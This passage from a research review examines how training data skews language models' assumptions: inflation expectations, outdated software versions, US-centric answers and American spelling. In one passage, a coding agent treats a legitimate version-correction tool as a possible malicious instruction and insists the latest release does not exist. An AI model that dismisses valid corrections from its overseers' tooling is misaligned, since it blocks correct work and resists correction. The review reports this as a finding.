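GPT-3.5 also failed to reproduce the age pattern among human respondents. After adjusting for income, housing and other characteristics, people aged 55 to 64 put past inflation about 5 points higher than those aged 16 to 24. Anesti and colleagues suggest that this could be because the older group had lived through earlier periods of high inflation. At temperature zero, the model's answers for the older group were 0.4 points lower than for the younger group.

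### Why did later models give higher answers?

Anesti and colleagues also asked a series of OpenAI models the question without price data, using 200 of the survey respondents and nine orderings of the answers. The average answer rose by about 3 percentage points with each later year of release. The trend appeared even among models with the same stated cutoff of September 2021, although those released in early 2023 seemed unaffected.

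The models may have picked up later information during post-training. The people who rated answers in 2023 were living through the cost of living crisis, and their ratings could have taught the models that prices were rising fast. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, consider it possible that raters pass on later knowledge during post-training. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, see no evidence that post-training extends the period a model knows about.

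The size of the trend gives some help in choosing between explanations. For text about 9.2% inflation to raise an average from 2.7% to 5.7%, it would need nearly half of the total weight:

0.54 × 2.7% + 0.46 × 9.2% = 5.7%

One or two extra years of web text could hardly have that much weight in a corpus that covers decades, but a small amount of post-training could, just as it changed the year OLMo 2 stated. So the trend probably doesn't come from simple averaging over a growing corpus, and leakage is at least a plausible explanation.

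Other explanations are possible. Later models may imitate households better, including their tendency to overestimate inflation. OpenAI's stated cutoffs may be wrong, in which case the later text could have entered during pretraining. The models also differ in size and design, and a change in how they handle a long list of options would shift the average even if they had learned the same things about prices.

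Questions about events in 2022 can help test for leakage. Anesti and colleagues asked their main model such questions, and it dated the start of Russia's military operation in Ukraine to February 2014 and gave no figure for inflation in February 2023. These checks cover only that model.

This study is the closest known parallel to an experience effect in a language model. GPT-3.5 was trained on text from a mostly calm period, and when asked about prices without being given price data, it answered as if the calm had continued. But lacking recent news is not an experience effect, and the underestimate disappeared once GPT-3.5 had the price data. The study also did not test a second model of the same design with a different training history, OpenAI has not published the training text, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

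### Changing the years behind a forecast

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-3.5 on text from the 1970s, but they can do the equivalent with a statistical equation. Stevanović did this for American inflation in 2021, using a standard equation:

inflation this month = α + ρ × inflation last month + new shock + θ × last month's shock

Without further shocks, the forecasts drift towards a long-run rate, m, at which inflation stays the same from month to month. This means m = α + ρm, so m = α ÷ (1 − ρ). Estimates from 1960 to 2020 data give α = 0.49 and ρ = 0.86, so the long-run rate is 3.5%. Estimates from 1973 to 1980 data give α = 0.83 and ρ = 0.90, which raises the long-run rate to 8.3%.

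Both versions started from December 2020. The first predicted average inflation of 3.52% for 2021, and the second predicted 6.19%. Actual inflation was 6.93%, so changing only the years removed nearly four-fifths of the first version's error.

More sophisticated methods did not close the gap. Five machine-learning models given about 128 economic series predicted 3.00% on average. An equation whose parameters could change over time did even worse, at 1.73%, because it had adapted to the falling prices of 2020. Similarly, a language model that is better at finding patterns won't necessarily avoid a skew in its data.

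Stevanović argues that the choice of decade was reasonable at the time, not only in hindsight, since supply problems and rising oil prices were already visible in December 2020, and reports that 34 of 56 alternative windows from the same era predicted between 5.5% and 8.5%. Giving more weight to an era helps only as far as that era resembles the period being predicted, and a second trial was less successful. For 1979, the same method with data from 1973 to 1975 predicted 9.08%, compared with 8.00% from the full sample and an actual figure of 12.45%.

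### "Experienced" and "young" economists

Stevanović then looked for the same effect in two language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o. The prompt asked the model to be an economist in 2021 and forecast that year's inflation from a file of economic data. In one version, the economist was "experienced" and had worked since the early 1970s, and remembered the oil embargo and the high inflation that followed. In another, the economist was "young" and had started in the mid-2000s. A third, neutral version gave no career history. Each model made five forecasts for each version at each of four points in the year, 120 in all.

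The experienced character predicted higher inflation than the young one every time, with the neutral character in between. In January the experienced and young characters differed by 1.45 points, close to the gap between older and younger Americans in household surveys that year.

Both models had read about the actual inflation of 2021, so their forecasts can't be taken at face value. Stevanović's solution is to look only at the difference between the characters. If hindsight raises both forecasts by the same amount, it cancels out:

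(experienced + hindsight) − (young + hindsight) = experienced − young

This comparison works only if hindsight affects both characters equally. The experienced character's prompt mentions the oil embargo and the inflation of the 1970s, which commentators often compared with 2021, so it could elicit more hindsight from the model. Stevanović replies that the gap shrank over the year as new data arrived, which a fixed amount of hindsight would not explain. Malmendier and Nagel's theory also predicts a shrinking gap, because younger people revise their expectations faster.

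But most of that narrowing is arithmetic. The forecasts are averages for the whole of 2021, and by October the data file already contained nine months of actual inflation, the same for both characters. Multiplying the gap by 12 and dividing by the number of months still to forecast corrects for this:

| Latest data in the file | Experienced | Young | Gap in the yearly average | Months to forecast | Gap per forecast month |
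|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 points | 12 | 1.5 points |
| March 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 points | 9 | 2.3 points |
| September 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 points | 3 | 1.5 points |

The monthly forecasts confirm the last row. For October, November and December, the experienced character predicted 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2%, and the young one predicted 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5%. Their forecasts were still as far apart as in January, despite nine months of high inflation. That looks more like characters staying in role than people learning at different speeds.

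A more basic problem is that the same model plays both economists, so the experiment tests role-play rather than the effect of the training text. The prompt also more or less supplies the answer, since it tells the young economist to start from the low, steady inflation of the previous 20 years.

In the Bank of England study, by contrast, the prompts gave each character's age but not what that person remembered or believed, and the human age pattern did not appear. The two studies used different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of the effect in Stevanović's experiment came from explicit instructions.

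Answers to the neutral character's prompt come closest to a model's default economic expectations. Giving that prompt to the yearly versions of ChronoGPT would help show whether the training period changes those expectations.

### How remembered statistics confuse the test

Models' memory of past statistics also complicates these tests. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had a training cutoff of October 2023, for American economic statistics going back to 1990. Its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for economic growth. For dates after the cutoff, the average errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points.

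GPT-4o kept using what it knew about the years after 2010 even when told to ignore it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed it to disregard everything after 2010 and predict whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters after, when it should have been guessing. For the few quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

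They also argue that a model's answers about its training period can't reveal what it would have expected without hindsight. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real error or an imitation of a forecaster who didn't know the outcome. If Claude, playing a young economist, predicts 2.42% inflation for 2021, it may be estimating what people believed in January 2021. The Bank of England study avoids this problem because its main model's training text ended before the inflation surge.

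Imperfect recall is a different problem, because it can look like a prior. Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly American statistics since the Second World War. It recalled unemployment and inflation well but missed many of the sharp swings in economic growth. Its growth figures often seemed to blend the first published estimate with later revisions. When the prompt asked for the final growth figure, the mixture that best fit the model's answers was about 59% final figure and 41% first estimate.

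The model also seemed to blend neighbouring quarters. When growth in the following quarter was one point above professional forecasts, the model's figure for the current quarter tended to be about 0.2 points higher, despite instructions in the prompt not to use later information. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the effect appeared only after they controlled for current and past growth.

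Suppose inflation was 2%, 8% and 2% in three successive quarters. A model that blends each quarter with its neighbours by averaging them would give 4% for the middle one. A researcher who checked only that quarter might attribute the low estimate to a prior learned from calm years. Checking the quarters on either side would distinguish the two explanations, because blending would make those estimates too high, while a prior from calm years would lower them or leave them unchanged.

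Claude's inflation figures for the 1970s were about one percentage point too high on average, and those for the 1950s and 1960s were also too high. These errors do not suggest that the low inflation of recent decades biased its recall of earlier ones, since that should have made the 1970s figures too low. Perhaps the model associates the whole period with high inflation because people write so much about it, but Crane and colleagues did not test this.

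Recall was also weaker for the months just before the cutoff, with errors roughly doubling over the final year for most of the statistics. News reports appear immediately, but books and academic papers follow months or years later, so the training data contains relatively little about the most recent conditions. An answer that resembles an earlier period may therefore reflect this lack of data about the latest one.

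### Which country's economy?

Most evidence on regional economic priors is about investment. *Biased echoes*, by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, studied the portfolios that language models recommend to private investors. The models put about 93% of the money into American shares, compared with 59% in a fund that tracks the world market, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks*. Fieberg and Hornuf earlier found a home bias in GPT-4's portfolios, a preference for the investor's own country.

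American text could produce this preference, but there are other possible explanations. A typical prompt in the St.Gallen tests described a 30-year-old with $10,000 to invest. The dollar sign suggests an American, and real investors also favour their own country. The models may also have learned that American shares had done well in recent years, which would be a skew towards a period as much as a place. A better test would be to repeat the question for investors in Germany, Kenya and Japan, with amounts in their own currencies. If the portfolios stayed at 93% American, a guess about the user's nationality could not explain them.

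One comparison of an American and a Chinese model found the opposite of home bias. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) had ChatGPT and DeepSeek (versions 4.1 and R1, according to slides by Wang and colleagues) assess the same Chinese companies. ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek about the companies' share prices and earnings, and less accurate. Boing Boing, in *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks*, reports that the study covered roughly 5,000 companies, and that ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher and its errors 13% larger.

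The likely reason is that Chinese media had published a lot of bad news about these companies, and most of it was missing from ChatGPT's training text. The difference between the models was larger where the gap in news coverage was larger, and smaller for companies also listed abroad. The difference disappeared when Cao and colleagues added Chinese news to the prompt.

That last result is the most informative because adding news changes only the information available, whereas two commercial models differ in far more than their training text. It points to missing facts rather than an inherited view of how companies perform. It also shows that geographic skew need not favour the dominant country, because a model trained on little text about a place may lack the bad news about it as well as the good.

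These studies concern shares, and provide little evidence on whether models carry one country's wages or price levels over to another. They also don't show a model's assumptions about how an economy works, which are closer to what a prior means here. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested these assumptions in 20 models, including some much newer than GPT-3.5. It started from 10,490 published findings about cause and effect, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. For 878 of them, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and the published result matched what one side would expect.

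Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention, and the average difference across all 20 was 10.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The gap was about as large after Lee and colleagues matched the questions for difficulty, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain it.

The models' predictions favoured the interventionist view in 59.5% of cases, close to the 57.7% of published results that did. This lean could come from the balance of economic writing in the training text, or from a political preference learned in post-training. Lee and colleagues did not test whether it depends on the period or country of the training text. Their questions do describe the setting of each finding, so a researcher could sort them by decade and country to check whether models wrongly apply the results of recent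 American studies elsewhere.

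## Do models' ideas about technology lag behind the present?

It is easier to test whether older text outweighs newer text for software than for the economy, because public registries record the date of every software release. A researcher can compare the version a model recommends with the newest version available at the model's training cutoff.

A model may recommend an outdated tool because the newer one came out after its training cutoff, or because its training data covered both tools but included far more text about the older one. Only the second case supports the hypothesis that models inherit the era that dominates their training text.

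### How an older tool can win

Suppose programmers publish 1,000 examples of a certain task each year for ten years. All the examples from the first nine years use the same tool. In the tenth year, the last before the model's cutoff, a better tool appears and 60% of that year's examples use it.

| | Old tool | New tool | New tool's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten years | 9,400 | 600 | 6% |
| Tenth year only | 400 | 600 | 60% |

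Most examples are undated, so a model that predicts them well learns to give the old tool a probability of 94%. If it always picks its most probable answer, it will recommend the old tool every time, even though most programmers have switched. A clue that points to the tenth year, such as another recent tool in the same project, would raise the new tool's probability to as much as 60%.

Even if everyone used the new tool from then on, it would need almost nine more years to catch up with the old one's total. The lag is shorter in a fast-growing field. If each year produced twice as many examples as the last, the tenth year would supply about half of the total, and the new tool's overall share would already be 30%.

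### Deprecated functions

Programmers rely on libraries, packages of ready-made code. When maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, meaning it still works but people should stop using it. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has replaced its function for least-squares fitting twice, in August 2019 and June 2021.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 passages of public code that used a function from one of these pairs, cut each passage off just before the function, and had seven models continue it. The models used the old, deprecated functions at a rate of 25–38%, according to Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) reports a rate of 37.4% for GPT-3.5, near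 the top of that range.

These rates are about what a model would score by simply matching the style of each passage, since 32% of the passages came from code that had used the old function. The models behaved very differently on these passages than on the rest, which suggests that they use the surrounding code as a clue to its age. The newer functions were also more than twice as common as the old ones in this public code, so older usage doesn't always outweigh newer usage. Some replacements may have come out too late to appear in some of the models' training data.

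*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) also suggests that old code in the prompt makes models more likely to use deprecated functions. Its strict score accepts only current functions, while its lenient score also accepts deprecated ones that still work. When the best of its specially adapted models wrote new code, the lenient score was about 32% and the strict score about 27%, a gap of 5 percentage points. When the same kind of model revised existing code to work in a different environment, the scores were 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points.

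### Library versions

The best evidence that older text can outweigh newer text comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and told them to note a version number beside each library they used. For every model, the median version had come out 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff. The gap was about 16 months for GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025. The 9-month and 31-month figures are less reliable because they depend on cutoffs taken from the models' own answers.

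The models also tended to choose the same versions. For Requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the answers gave version 2.31.0, although it has had more than 50 releases. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that mentions of an older version have had more time to accumulate in documentation and project files, as in the worked example.

The study could exaggerate the lag in two ways. About three-quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, so they may have prompted the models to choose older versions. Also, some libraries rarely change. If a library had released nothing for a year before the cutoff, even a model that always chose the latest version would appear to be 12 months behind. Measuring the lag by the number of newer releases available at the cutoff would avoid this second problem.

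In a further test, Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the models' code on several releases of Python, using the library versions the models chose. The tasks were separate from the Stack Overflow questions, so the age of those questions can't have affected the result. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 91% of the programs installed and passed an automatic check on Python 3.10, but only 34% did on Python 3.12. Python 3.12 came out in October 2023, before the cutoff of every model in the study. Nine of the ten models did worse on 3.12 than on 3.10, partly because many older library versions need a component that 3.12 no longer includes.

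GPT-5.4 was the exception, scoring slightly higher on Python 3.12 than on 3.10 (79% against 75%). Its score fell to 28% on 3.14, but that version came out in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so missing information could explain the drop.

A model's outdated knowledge of libraries doesn't always affect the finished program, because an installer normally fetches the latest release when the list of required libraries gives no version. GPT-5.4 gave versions for 95% of libraries when Wang, Wu and colleagues asked for notes in the code, but for only 6% when they asked for a separate list instead.

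### When the model can look things up

Newer models often work as coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two agents on 60 tasks, three times each, without mentioning any library. In the runs where the agent used the expected library, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent chose an outdated version 29% of the time and the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent 39% of the time.

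Most of these errors came from GitHub Actions, a service that automates tasks for software projects. It has no standard command that fetches the latest version of a component, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory, and all 30 of each agent's runs used outdated versions. They typically gave version 4 of one common component when the latest was 7.0.1. Neither agent chose an outdated version in the Python or JavaScript tasks, where they mostly used commands that look up the latest release. Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

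In the tasks that used Maven, a system for Java projects, Opus checked the online registry in 24 of 30 runs and chose an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek checked it in only 14 and chose an outdated version in 19.

These rates combine the two causes, because Sharma and colleagues compared every choice with the releases available on 2 October 2026, and some of those releases may have come out after the models' cutoffs. Some of the outdated choices were deliberate. Both agents used an old version of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on an old version of Java. In another run, DeepSeek found the latest release of a database library but chose an older one "for predictability". Post-training that rewards caution could produce such a choice, whatever the balance of the training text.

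Sharma and colleagues then added a program that blocks outdated versions and gives the agent the version to use. When their first choice was outdated, the agents ended up with the latest release in 93% (Opus) and 96% (DeepSeek) of runs. But in 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek's reasoning described the correction as a possible malicious instruction, much as Gemini 3 had disputed the date, and in one case it included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist".

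Documentation helps too, though less reliably. Ashik and colleagues tested 11 older models on 270 Python library changes released after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could only have learned of them from the prompt. With a short description of the change, 75% of the answers tried to follow it, and 43% of those ran successfully. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. The share of all answers that tried to follow the change and ran successfully therefore rose from roughly a third to three-fifths.

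General advice in the prompt helped much less than specific version numbers. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-5.4's answers included a library version with a known security flaw. Telling the model to avoid such versions lowered the share to 44%, while giving it suitable version numbers lowered it to 11%.

### Established tools and languages

Models may also prefer a long-established library to a newer competitor. This preference is harder to judge than an outdated version number, because the established library may be the better choice.

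*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write code without naming a library. When asked to start a web server project, the models used Flask, from 2010, in 88% of their answers and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%. For data tasks they often used pandas, also from 2010, but never Polars, a faster-growing alternative from 2020.

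Age alone does not explain these choices. For distributed computing (splitting work between several machines), the models used Dask, from 2015, in 52% of answers and Celery, from 2009, in 0.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose FastAPI more often than the older Flask. The amount of training text about a tool may matter more than its age, but Twist and colleagues could not check this because model developers rarely publish their training code.

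The models also used Python more often than other programming languages. Twist and colleagues asked them for five kinds of project that need high speed or close control of the computer, for which programmers often prefer languages such as C++ or Rust. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. Yet when asked to list the best languages for these projects, the models ranked the language they used most first in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Apparently, they could recommend alternatives that they did not use by default.

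Training text alone may not explain this preference. Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, only in 2024. Twist and colleagues therefore suspect that model developers either gave Python extra weight in the training text or encouraged its use in post-training.

Established tools also have advantages. They have more documentation, more people know how to use them, and they usually work well with other software. Twist and colleagues identified promising newer libraries by how quickly they gained stars, a kind of bookmark on GitHub, but a rise in stars doesn't show that a library suits a particular task. A more informative test would compare the models' choices with those of experienced programmers given the same tasks in the same year.

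Preferences can differ even between models from the same developer. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports 2,430 runs of Anthropic's coding agent using three models. Its publisher, Amplifying, says Sonnet 4.5 favours established tools and Opus 4.6 favours newer ones. Overall, the most common choice was to build from scratch, which happened in 12 of 20 tool categories. A simple preference for well-known tools doesn't easily explain this. However, building from scratch has an advantage in the count because it can occur in many categories, while each named tool belongs to one.

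Coding agents may show less of this skew in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents proposed to real projects. The agents used a wide variety of libraries and usually handled the version well when they added a new one. But they added a new library in only 1.3% of the changes, so most of the variety probably reflects what the projects already used.

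### What models say about AI

Even a short lag could matter in models' ideas about AI, because AI systems improve so quickly. But there is little evidence on what models believe about AI, and none of it measures a lag directly.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey that used the same question, AI researchers' median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

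Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training text, including published surveys of experts, and that post-training also shapes their answers. In 18% of answers, the model's explanation referred to surveys, forecasters or other experts. Newer models did not give higher or lower estimates than older ones, but more expensive models gave somewhat higher ones. The question has no known right answer, so a 10% estimate can't show whether a model's ideas about AI are out of date.

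*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, and remained so even after repeated failures. This is some evidence against the idea that old text makes models underrate AI, because a model that judged itself by older descriptions of weaker systems should underestimate what it can do. But a model could be overconfident about its own work and still have an outdated idea of what other systems can do.

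Neither study asked models which AI systems are the latest, what AI in general can do, or when they expect particular advances. So the good evidence that models recommend outdated software doesn't show whether their broader expectations of technology are also outdated. A direct test could list AI achievements from each of the last several years and ask models with different cutoffs whether AI had accomplished them yet. If a model often answered no for achievements from well before its cutoff, but answered correctly once the prompt gave the current date, older text would be a likely cause.

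## Do models assume that the user lives in the United States?

Researchers can use questions about laws and public services to test which country a model assumes, much as they check software answers against dates in package registries. For example, the right answer to "When does the tax year end?" depends on the country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report from the 2026 tax season that accountants in Canada had to correct AI-generated advice based on American tax rules.

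A model that gives an American answer may have assumed that the user lives in the United States, or it may be listing the rules of several countries, including the United States. A single score for "US bias" can mix these two cases.

### The LocQA test

In April 2026, Mor-Lan and colleagues released LocQA, a set of 44 questions about matters that differ between countries, such as the legal drinking age, the shape of a stop sign and the start of the fiscal year. Annotators translated each question into 12 languages without adding any hint of a country. They also wrote the correct answers for 49 locales, each a country paired with one of its languages, for a total of 2,156 answers. The researchers gave 32 models the bare questions, and a separate model identified which of the listed answers each reply contained. When people checked 80 of its judgements, they agreed with 92%.

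The measure of US bias is an excess-default score. For one language,

US bias = average over all questions of [U − s/n]

U is 1 if the reply includes the US answer and 0 if it doesn't. The language has n listed countries, and s of them have the same answer as the United States. The fraction s/n corrects for shared answers.

For example, a model might be asked in French for the emergency phone number. LocQA lists seven countries for French, and only Canada shares the American number, 911. A reply of "911" therefore adds 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 to the total before averaging, while "112", which is correct in France, adds 0 − 1/7 = −0.14. A reply that gives 112 for France and 911 for Canada also adds 0.86, although it is right about both.

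The correction matters most when every local answer matches the American one. In Google Research's published *LocQA* data, the first workday of the week is Monday in the United States and Sunday in Israel. "Monday" therefore counts fully against a model that answers in Hebrew (1 − 0), but not at all against one that answers in Italian, where the local answer is also Monday (1 − 1).

Mor-Lan and colleagues averaged the scores over the 11 languages other than English. The US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% that shared answers alone would produce, so the average bias was 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for Grok 4.

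A low score can also mean that a model gave few definite answers. About 18% of replies contained neither a correct local answer nor the US one, and this share ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave definite answers more often tended to have higher US bias. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers excluded replies that contained neither answer.

Among the topics, questions about the state and country had the largest excess of US answers, at 41% of replies against an expected 10%. For law, the figures were 59% and 54%, but that doesn't show that models adapt legal answers well, because the category has only three questions and two of them, on jaywalking fines and pepper spray, have yes-or-no answers that many countries share. Another nine questions are about language, such as the longest word in the dictionary. A model that answers one of these with an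 English word is treating English as the default language, which is different from assuming that the user lives in the United States.

### Replacing the local answer or adding to it

Most of the excess came from replies that mentioned the United States unnecessarily, and relatively little from replies that got the country wrong:

| What the reply does | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the US answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | In Korean, gives the phone codes of South Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
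| Chooses the US answer when it is correct in only some of the language's countries | 8.7% | In Spanish, gives 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number |
| Replaces the local answer with the US one | 6.5% | In French, gives the date of the US constitution |
| Explicitly compares the local answer with the US | 1.4% | In Spanish, explains Spanish verbs by contrast with English |

In most of the remaining replies with a US answer, that answer was also correct locally.

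Only the 6.5% clearly answer for the wrong country. The 8.7% are ambiguous, since "911" in a Spanish reply may refer to Mexico's emergency number. The Korean reply in the table gives the user the right code along with two irrelevant ones, and also mentions Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues did not calculate a similar score for any other foreign country, so their results show that models often mention the United States unnecessarily, but not how much more often than they mention Japan or Britain.

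Wang and Suresh gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts on legal and administrative topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. They recorded the main country whose rules each reply relied on, so a passing mention of the United States did not count. With no further instructions, about 24% of the replies in English relied on American rules, and most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. About half of the replies in Chinese relied on Chinese rules, and only 1% on American ones. A model can therefore mention the United States often in other languages but rarely assume that the user is American.

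When the instructions asked for a single best answer, the American share of the English replies rose to 74.5%. Like the multiple-choice political tests, this instruction forced a choice, so the figure shows which country the models default to, not how they usually reply. Chinese-made models defaulted to the United States more often than American-made ones (81% against 70%), which is evidence that the developer's nationality is not the cause.

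*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real chatbot users' English queries about subjects such as health, money and law. About 9% of the replies used American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the query called for them. This rate is lower than in the other tests, probably because many everyday questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. With web search on, the overall rate was 13%, though it fell for Gemini. Access to current information does not necessarily remove the American default, perhaps because a search in English also finds many American pages.

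### Which countries get left out

Some languages in LocQA belong to several countries, so Mor-Lan and colleagues also measured which of these the models favoured:

regional bias = country's share of the model's matching answers ÷ its share of the correct answers

A value above 1 means that a country appears more often than its share of the data suggests. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored above 1, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored below 1. In French, France scored above 1, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored below 1. In English, even Australia and New Zealand scored below 1.

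A country's score rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in its number of speakers. This logarithmic curve explained 41% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.41), compared with 14% for a straight line.

Population leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, although Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines". The hypothesis also concerns the amount of training text, which need not follow population. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers but far fewer French web pages than France. The image captions that *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* examines tended to mention countries with larger economies more often, so wealth may matter here too. Repeating the analysis with the amount of text about each country in place of population would test the hypothesis more directly.

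### Does the text alone explain the bias?

In LocQA, pretraining text alone did not determine how much US bias a model had. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the post-trained version had more US bias in every family. The post-trained models mostly had less regional bias, spreading their answers more evenly among the countries that share a language.

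The post-trained models list more answers, which could explain both the rise in US bias and the fall in regional bias. The increase in the number of answers correlated very strongly with the rise in US bias (0.95) and more weakly with the fall in regional bias (0.47), though the weaker correlation could be due to chance. A model that lists four Spanish-speaking countries instead of one is fairer to the small ones, but it also has more opportunities to mention the United States.

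This means the pretraining text can't be the only cause, but it could still be one. Larger base models had more US bias than smaller ones, before any post-training. The habit of listing several answers also doesn't determine which countries go on the list. A model could have learned to add the United States from its pretraining text, from example answers by American writers, or from both. The simplest next step would be to repeat the comparison using only replies that give a single answer. If the post-trained models still showed more US bias, post-training must have strengthened the US default as well as lengthened the replies.

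Models still gave some American answers when the prompt began with a label naming another country, such as "Locale: Mexico". The more accurate models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were American answers. A larger share can still mean fewer American answers. For example, a model with 2 American answers among 4 errors has a higher share than one with 5 among 20.

### American English from the corpus to the answer

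Spelling is easier to trace through training than tax rules, because the American and British forms of a word mean the same thing. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* follows 1,813 pairs of American and British forms through each stage of development. Some pairs differ in spelling, such as -ize and -ise endings, and others are different words for the same thing.

American spellings made up 73% of the matches in Wikipedia, 87% in a collection of books, and between 73% and 87% in the other four pretraining corpora. The American share was smaller, at 61–75%, for pairs of different words rather than different spellings. American forms were also the majority in each of 21 public post-training datasets, and made up 76% of matches overall. Their share was 81% in the datasets that record which answers people prefer or consider safe.

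The imbalance also appears in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs about 5% more tokens for the British spellings than for the American ones, and 16% more for the British vocabulary. Developers sometimes reuse one another's tokenizers, which can pass such differences on. StableLM 2, from a British company, splits all the words in the study exactly as GPT-4 does.

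The researchers then tested whether models consider American forms more likely. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and calculated

gap = average of −log P(token) in the British sentence − the same average in the American sentence

A positive gap means the British sentence was harder for the model to predict. The comparison included only pairs with equal numbers of tokens, to keep the tokenizer from distorting the result. The gap was positive for all five base models and their five post-trained versions, and it was larger after post-training in every family.

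Models also wrote mostly in American English. Ten models wrote short answers to factual questions, and an automatic classifier with 93% accuracy labelled 69–79% of each model's answers as American English. Asking for British English lowered GPT-4o's share from 79% to 45%, but StableLM 2's only from 74% to 70%.

The share of answers in American spelling is close to the American share of spellings in most of the corpora, as the mixture equation would predict, although one figure counts whole answers and the other counts words. The base models' preference for American forms must come from pretraining, and the later increase must come from further training. However, the researchers did not retrain a model on different text, and the public datasets they examined may not be the ones these models learned from. Spelling is also only indirect evidence of where a model assumes the user lives, since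 a model can explain British tax law in American spelling.

### From documents to food and clothing

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) is a more detailed study that connects a model's answers to individual documents. It used OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model, because the model's pretraining corpus is public and searchable. The model completed sentences about food, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing.

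For every food or garment in the answers, they looked for documents that connected it to the culture. Under the main rule, a document counted if it named that culture at least as often as all the others combined, and named it within 2,048 tokens of the item. They then calculated

contribution score = documents connecting the item to the culture ÷ all documents mentioning the item

Suppose a dish appears in 1,000 documents and 400 of them connect it to India, giving India a score of 0.4. If that score is much higher than the scores of the other cultures for which the model named the dish, Li and colleagues classify it as a dish the model has memorised for India.

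The model memorised more foods and garments for cultures that appeared in more documents (rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.54, respectively). It had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. When a culture had little text, the model often associated it with items from a culture that had more. For example, it associated Koreans with kimonos, a garment it had memorised for Japan.

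Most answers were generic. Items that the model named for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice and jeans, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. In the clothing data, almost all generic items appeared at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. Memorised foods made up 42% of the answers for Mexicans and none of those for Trinidadians.

These results are good evidence that sparse text leads to vague or borrowed answers. Post-training is an unlikely cause, since the sentences tested pretraining without an assistant's habits. The correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because a culture with more documents has more chances to pass the test for memorisation. Because the prompts named the culture every time, Li and colleagues show what a model can write about a place that rarely appears in its training text, but not which place it assumes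 when the user doesn't mention one.

### Values surveys

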